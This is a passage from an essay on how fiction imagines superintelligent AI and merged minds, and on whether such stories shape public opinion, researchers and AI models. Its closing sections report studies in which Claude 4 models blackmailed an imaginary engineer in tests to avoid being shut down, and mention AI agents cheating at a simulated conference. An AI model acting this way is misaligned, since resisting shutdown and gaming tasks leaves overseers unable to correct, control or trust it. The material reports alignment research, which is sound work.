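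HAL is one large computer that Bowman can disable by removing parts in a single room, whereas disconnecting one copy of a current model would leave the others running. Clarke told Ebert that nobody had expected computers to become so small and common, and the astronauts in the film still take notes on clipboards.

### The makers of the monoliths

The aliens never appear in the film, but Clarke gives their history in the novel. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke’s Prediction* quotes part of it. Once their machines were better than their bodies, they moved their brains, and later only their thoughts, into "shining new homes of metal and plastic". Eventually they learned to store their minds in the structure of space itself and no longer needed matter.

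Kubrick described a similar progression in a 1968 interview with Playboy. He speculated that biological species might become "immortal machine entities" and then beings of "pure energy and spirit", whose intelligence humans could not grasp. In another interview that year, available on the website Archivio Kubrick, he included a part-animal, part-machine stage before the fully machine one.

The aliens' development is quite different from the three-tier sequence. The stage that combines living things and machines comes early and doesn't last, and nobody has to build an AGI because the aliens turn themselves into machines. Their path is more like Vinge's third route to superhuman intelligence, in which people and computers become more and more closely joined.

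Kubrick told Playboy that such beings might finally become "an integrated collective immortal consciousness". This collective would contain no people, and by then no machines. He also said that he was only speculating, so he didn't really believe anything about these beings.

The aliens are superintelligent if Kubrick's description is right, but what they do in the story doesn't prove it. Their monolith still works after four million years, and they can turn a man into something else. These feats might show only that they have had a very long time to develop their technology. A visitor from 1700 would find a mobile phone miraculous, although human brains have hardly changed since then. Kubrick mentioned Clarke's view that technology fifty thousand years ahead of ours would seem like magic.

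The aliens also show that an extremely intelligent being can know little about things it has seen only from far away. In the novel, they copy Bowman's room from a television programme, but the telephone directory has blank pages and the food packets all contain the same blue substance. In a 1980 interview quoted in The Forward's *Stanley Kubrick Explains The Ending Of ‘2001’ (Kind Of)*, Kubrick similarly compared the film's bedroom to a zoo enclosure whose keepers had tried to make something their animal would like and got it slightly wrong.

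### The Star Child and Halman

Stork describes *2001* as a meditation on the evolution of intelligence, from the first tools through HAL to the Star Child. Because the Star Child comes after HAL, it is easy to see as the next step after AI, in which humans and machines combine.

The Star Child is one transformed human, not a merger of human and machine. Bowman becomes it after disconnecting HAL, the only intelligent machine on his ship, and HAL contributes nothing to the change. The aliens transform him, perhaps with the help of a monolith, just as they changed his ancestors. Even if they used a monolith, it changed him without becoming part of him.

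The Star Child may be a superintelligence, though there is little evidence for this. At the end of the novel, it detonates nuclear weapons orbiting the Earth and considers itself master of the world, but isn't sure what to do next. Clarke told Ebert that the film's last shot implies the future is wide open and that people have at least some control over it.

Clarke's later novels come closer to combining a person with a machine. In *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Bowman exists without a body, and HAL joins him as another bodiless mind. By *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), the two have merged into one being, whom other characters call Halman. Clarke said that the four books were not exactly sequels and took place in "parallel universes", so Halman isn't evidence of what the Star Child meant in 1968.

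Halman has a human part and a machine part, so it is at most a very small collective. If the two minds have merged completely, it is a single mind rather than a collective, like a person whose brain has two halves.

A better example comes later in *3001*, when people fear that a monolith has received orders to destroy humanity. They have computer viruses but no way to get them into the monolith. Halman, who lives inside the monolith's memory, can carry them in. The plan works, though neither the people nor Halman could have done it alone.

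## How other fiction pictures superintelligence and merged minds

Halman and the people in *3001* need each other, which is unusual in fiction about very intelligent machines. In most such stories, people can contribute little once a superintelligence exists, so they obey it, live on what it provides, are left without it or become part of it.

### One machine in charge

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because a computer won't panic. Colossus discovers a similar machine in the Soviet Union, and the two begin exchanging multiplication and soon reach mathematics that no human knows. Then they merge and address the world in a single voice, promising to end war, famine and disease if people obey.

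Colossus plans better than HAL, and it notices when technicians secretly try to disable its missiles. But much of its power comes from the missiles rather than its intelligence. A very simple program could also hold the world hostage if it controlled the same weapons and was set to fire them if anyone tried to switch it off.

The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are much friendlier. They run enormous spaceships and artificial worlds where nobody has to work. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls the series the "most sustained fictional imagining" of government by benevolent AI. Banks gives the Minds different personalities and opinions, and in *Excession* (1996) some of them conspire without the others' knowledge. Even superintelligences who know almost everything can disagree about what to do, because they may want different things.

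In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She eventually admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She compares their relationship to a book whose words are drifting further apart. Talking to a person might seem much like this to one of Bostrom's speed superintelligences.

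Samantha and the other operating systems then leave together. The film adds the possibility that a superintelligence would lose interest in people rather than serve or rule them. It is less clear why she has to stop talking to Theodore, since a mind that can hold 8,316 conversations at once could presumably keep talking to him too.

### A network that wakes up

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story from the mid-1960s, imagines something like the waking network that Vinge later listed among his routes to superhuman intelligence. Just after satellites link the world's telephone exchanges, every telephone on Earth rings at once. Some engineers work out that the network now has enough switches to behave like a brain, and that the ringing was its equivalent of a baby's first cry.

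The story's most useful idea is that nobody planned this mind, so nobody gave it any aims or an off switch. The biology is less convincing, because a brain is more than a large number of connected parts. Phones join a network of billions of others without becoming conscious, even though the chip in a modern phone has over ten billion transistors.

Clarke's network also differs from Vinge's in what it is made of. Vinge's included the users, while Clarke's people only make the calls.

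### Minds that merge

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) contains several kinds of shared mind. On one planet, flocks of small birdlike creatures think together by radio, and only the flock as a whole is intelligent. The narrator, an Englishman whose mind is travelling through space, joins a different kind of group, made up of explorers from many worlds who are each intelligent on their own. They come to think as one while remaining distinct individuals.

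In Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the last generation of human children merges into a cosmic mind. The merger involves no machines, and the children don't choose it. Their parents lose them completely, because the children no longer recognise anything their parents care about. Even if the result is a superintelligence, it is hard to say that humanity has become one, because most living humans are left out.

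The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are the best-known human-machine collective in fiction. They capture people of many species, put machines into their bodies and link their minds. Each captive becomes a "drone" whose knowledge all the others share.

The Borg learn quickly in this way, but they also share their mistakes. In a 1990 episode, the crew of the Enterprise rescue their captain from the Borg and use his remaining link to send an order to sleep. The entire Borg ship obeys in the middle of a battle, because none of its thousands of drones is independent enough to recognize the order as a mistake.

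### "The Last Question"

Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) comes closest to the popular picture of three tiers in sequence. Over ten trillion years, people repeatedly ask a computer whether anything can stop the universe from running down. Physics predicts that entropy, a measure of disorder, will increase until the stars have gone out and no useful energy is left.

The first computer, Multivac, has helped people reach other planets and has worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight. But it still needs attendants to feed it data, rephrase questions for it and translate its answers. If Multivac and its attendants count as a unit, the story begins with a human-machine collective rather than ending with one.

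People do less and less as the computers improve. Thousands of years later, everyone can consult the Galactic AC through a two-inch cube, much as people now use a phone to reach an AI model in a distant data centre. By the time of the Universal AC, people have long since stopped helping to build the computers. Each computer designs its successor, which absorbs the older one's data and individuality.

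This is recursive self-improvement, described nine years before Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion. But Asimov's version is extremely slow, because each Universal AC spends a million years or more collecting the data it needs to build a better one.

The computers always answer that they don't have enough data, but not everyone reports this honestly. When a computer on a family's spaceship prints the answer, the father tells his frightened daughters that it has promised to take care of everything, then destroys the printout. A group can therefore end up with a false belief even when its machine is right.

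Asimov's machines are less careful about what is possible in principle. The Cosmic AC claims that "no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances", but Turing had proved in 1936 that there are problems no program can solve.

Towards the end, all human minds have blended into one, called Man, which still talks to the computer as a separate being. Then Man's minds fuse with the computer, one at a time. After the last has joined and the universe has died, the computer finds the answer. Nobody is left to hear it, so the computer demonstrates it by saying "Let there be light!"

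The final mind is easier to read as an artificial superintelligence that has absorbed humanity than as a human-machine collective. People supplied the question, but the machine finds the answer by working through every possible relationship in the data it has collected. Nothing in the story shows that the machine would have failed without the human minds inside it. Those minds may have provided some of the data, but Asimov doesn't say so.

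### Loss or fulfilment?

Asimov writes that each person's loss of identity was "somehow not a loss but a gain". The Borg similarly claim that their captives become part of something closer to perfection. Viewers don't believe them, partly because the captives scream. In Asimov's story, people seem to join willingly, although by then the alternative is to wait alone in a dying universe.

Consent is an important difference, but it doesn't show that either merger is good for the people who join. After the fusion, only the merged mind can judge whether they gained from it. For example, when a starship's crew cuts off Seven of Nine, a later *Star Trek* character, from the Borg, she at first demands to go back. She may really want this, or her demand may be an effect of years inside the collective.

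Real groups of people and machines work quite differently from most of these mergers:

| | Do people choose to join? | Do they remain distinct? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers in *Star Maker* | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Children in *Childhood's End* | No | No | No |
| Humanity in "The Last Question" | Apparently | No | No |
| The Borg | No | Hardly | Usually only if outsiders remove them |
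| A hospital team with an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Borg and Asimov's final mind both lack most of what makes such a team useful, including a real division of labour. Borg drones do different jobs, but they have access to the same knowledge. In a hospital, the surgeon doesn't need to know everything the anaesthetist knows, and trying to learn it would leave less time for surgery.

Merging minds could also remove useful disagreement. In Zöller and colleagues' study, doctors and language models diagnosed cases well together because they made different mistakes. If the doctors had merged with the models and come to think exactly like them, that advantage would have disappeared.

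The freedom to leave helps the group as well as its members. If half the nurses in a hospital resign after it installs a new AI system, the managers learn that something is wrong. The Borg never get this kind of warning because their members are not free to leave. Banks includes it in the Culture, where a faction that opposes a war breaks away.

### Recurring hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The stories above provide an example of each pair:

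| Hope | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: living much longer | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Asimov's people become immortal, then merge |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The Culture's people have no need to work, and its Minds can do most things better |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | Theodore falls in love with Samantha |
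| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | Colossus guards America, then rules it |

In their account, control links each hope to its fear. American leaders are pleased with Colossus until it stops taking orders, though its abilities have barely changed. The Royal Society describes a separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that also found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring theme in films about AI.

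Asimov's ending fits the categories awkwardly, because the loss of identity that most people would fear is presented as the fulfilment of a hope.

### Does fiction change public opinion?

A survey of stories doesn't show what audiences believe, so Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked people in Britain about eight claims based on the same hopes and fears. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer, made people more excited than concerned. Fiction may not explain these responses, because people might worry about losing their jobs to AI even if they had never seen a film about it.

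The best recent evidence on how people use fiction comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half of them interviewed before the release of ChatGPT and half after. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the student expected.

The bad futures the students imagined were vivid and often came from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, while the good ones were mostly vague or resembled the present with more household robots. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

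Few of them treated the films as predictions. Most thought the stories exaggerated something partly true, and many thought the worst outcomes were a century or two away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but the interviews suggest that fiction affects what people can easily picture more than what they expect.

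Surveys don't show that science fiction simply makes people afraid, either. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans, found that watching science fiction was associated with support for AI image generators, possibly because people who already like technology watch more of it. A Hungarian review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

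### Influence on researchers

Genewein and colleagues suggest several forms that a society of superintelligent AIs might take. In one, which they compare to the Borg, huge numbers of similar agents constantly share what they know and cooperate extremely closely. Another is a changing mixture of very different AIs that compete as if in a market. A third is a virtual world whose inhabitants can restore themselves from backups, so dying might hardly matter.

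The comparison with the Borg helps explain the idea quickly, but it isn't evidence that *Star Trek* inspired it. Genewein and colleagues base the idea on the fact that programs can copy themselves and share experience. Unlike the Borg, the collective they describe contains no captured people.

In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler argues that most stories about AI are by and for young white men, and that this directly influences researchers and their work. Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules his fictional robots must obey. She finds this "slightly terrifying", because Asimov invented the laws to produce good plots. But the reference doesn't show that the Navy designed anything differently.

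The Royal Society heard evidence from qualitative research that science fiction has a significant influence on AI researchers, and recommended a large survey to measure it. For now, the evidence is mostly examples. Vinge, for instance, wrote both science fiction and the essay that popularised the Singularity, but it is hard to know whether his fiction shaped the theory or the reverse.

### Influence on AI models

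AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about AI. If most machines in those stories lie and kill to avoid being switched off, a model might learn that AIs behave this way.

Anthropic suspects that this happened to Claude. In tests in 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an imaginary engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that safety training had not prepared the models for situations where they could act as well as talk, so they treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

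The researchers then trained models on new stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories need any special content, or whether any set of stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

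These results show that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. The technical post says only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic has more confidently blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could also include news and research about the dangers of AI.

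A more direct test is to train models from the beginning on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four small language models. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. The additional documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, and covered situations like those in some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

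| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than examples of bad behaviour. All four models then received the same further training, including some on safety. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI behaved *better* than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it.

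*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports less encouraging results with the same documents and a model similar to the company's o4-mini. The documents had the expected effect on questions like those in the table, but the effect was smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, training on documents about good AI rather than bad AI made little consistent difference. One exception was a blackmail test, where the documents about good AI helped. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and says that using other documents, or adding them earlier in training, might work better.

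There is good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about AI. The evidence that science fiction made any released model misbehave is much weaker, because none of these experiments removed only the fiction.

### One villain with one voice

Fiction may mislead people even if it doesn't frighten them. The Royal Society points out that stories need conflict, and that a world where nothing goes wrong is dull to read about. A single villain with a single voice is the easiest way to provide that conflict, but it also suggests that the problem can be solved easily, by finding the villain and switching it off.

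Real AI failures often have no villain. For example, no mastermind directed the AI agents that cheated at the simulated mathematics conference, and a program can unfairly reject loan applications without any evil intent. The Royal Society worries that dramatic stories draw attention away from problems like these.

Vicsek and Pinter mention a different danger, that people may dismiss a real risk because it sounds like science fiction. For example, viewers would believe a film about an AI that blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down, but people might find the same story harder to believe in a news report.

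The best argument for fiction is that it lets people think about strange minds before they meet them. The researcher Nina Beguš told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that fiction can be a "public space for experimentation and reflection" because it doesn't have to match existing technology. In 2013 it seemed bizarre that Samantha could talk to thousands of people at once, but every popular chatbot now does. Readers of Stapledon may wonder how many minds one of his flocks contains, and it is reasonable to ask the same about a million copies of one AI model.

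Researchers could easily test whether such stories improve people's judgement about real AI by giving *Star Maker* to half of a group of volunteers and a thriller about a killer robot to the other half. Outside an experiment, most people would probably end up with the thriller. When the students in Budapest imagined the future, many of them thought first of Terminator.
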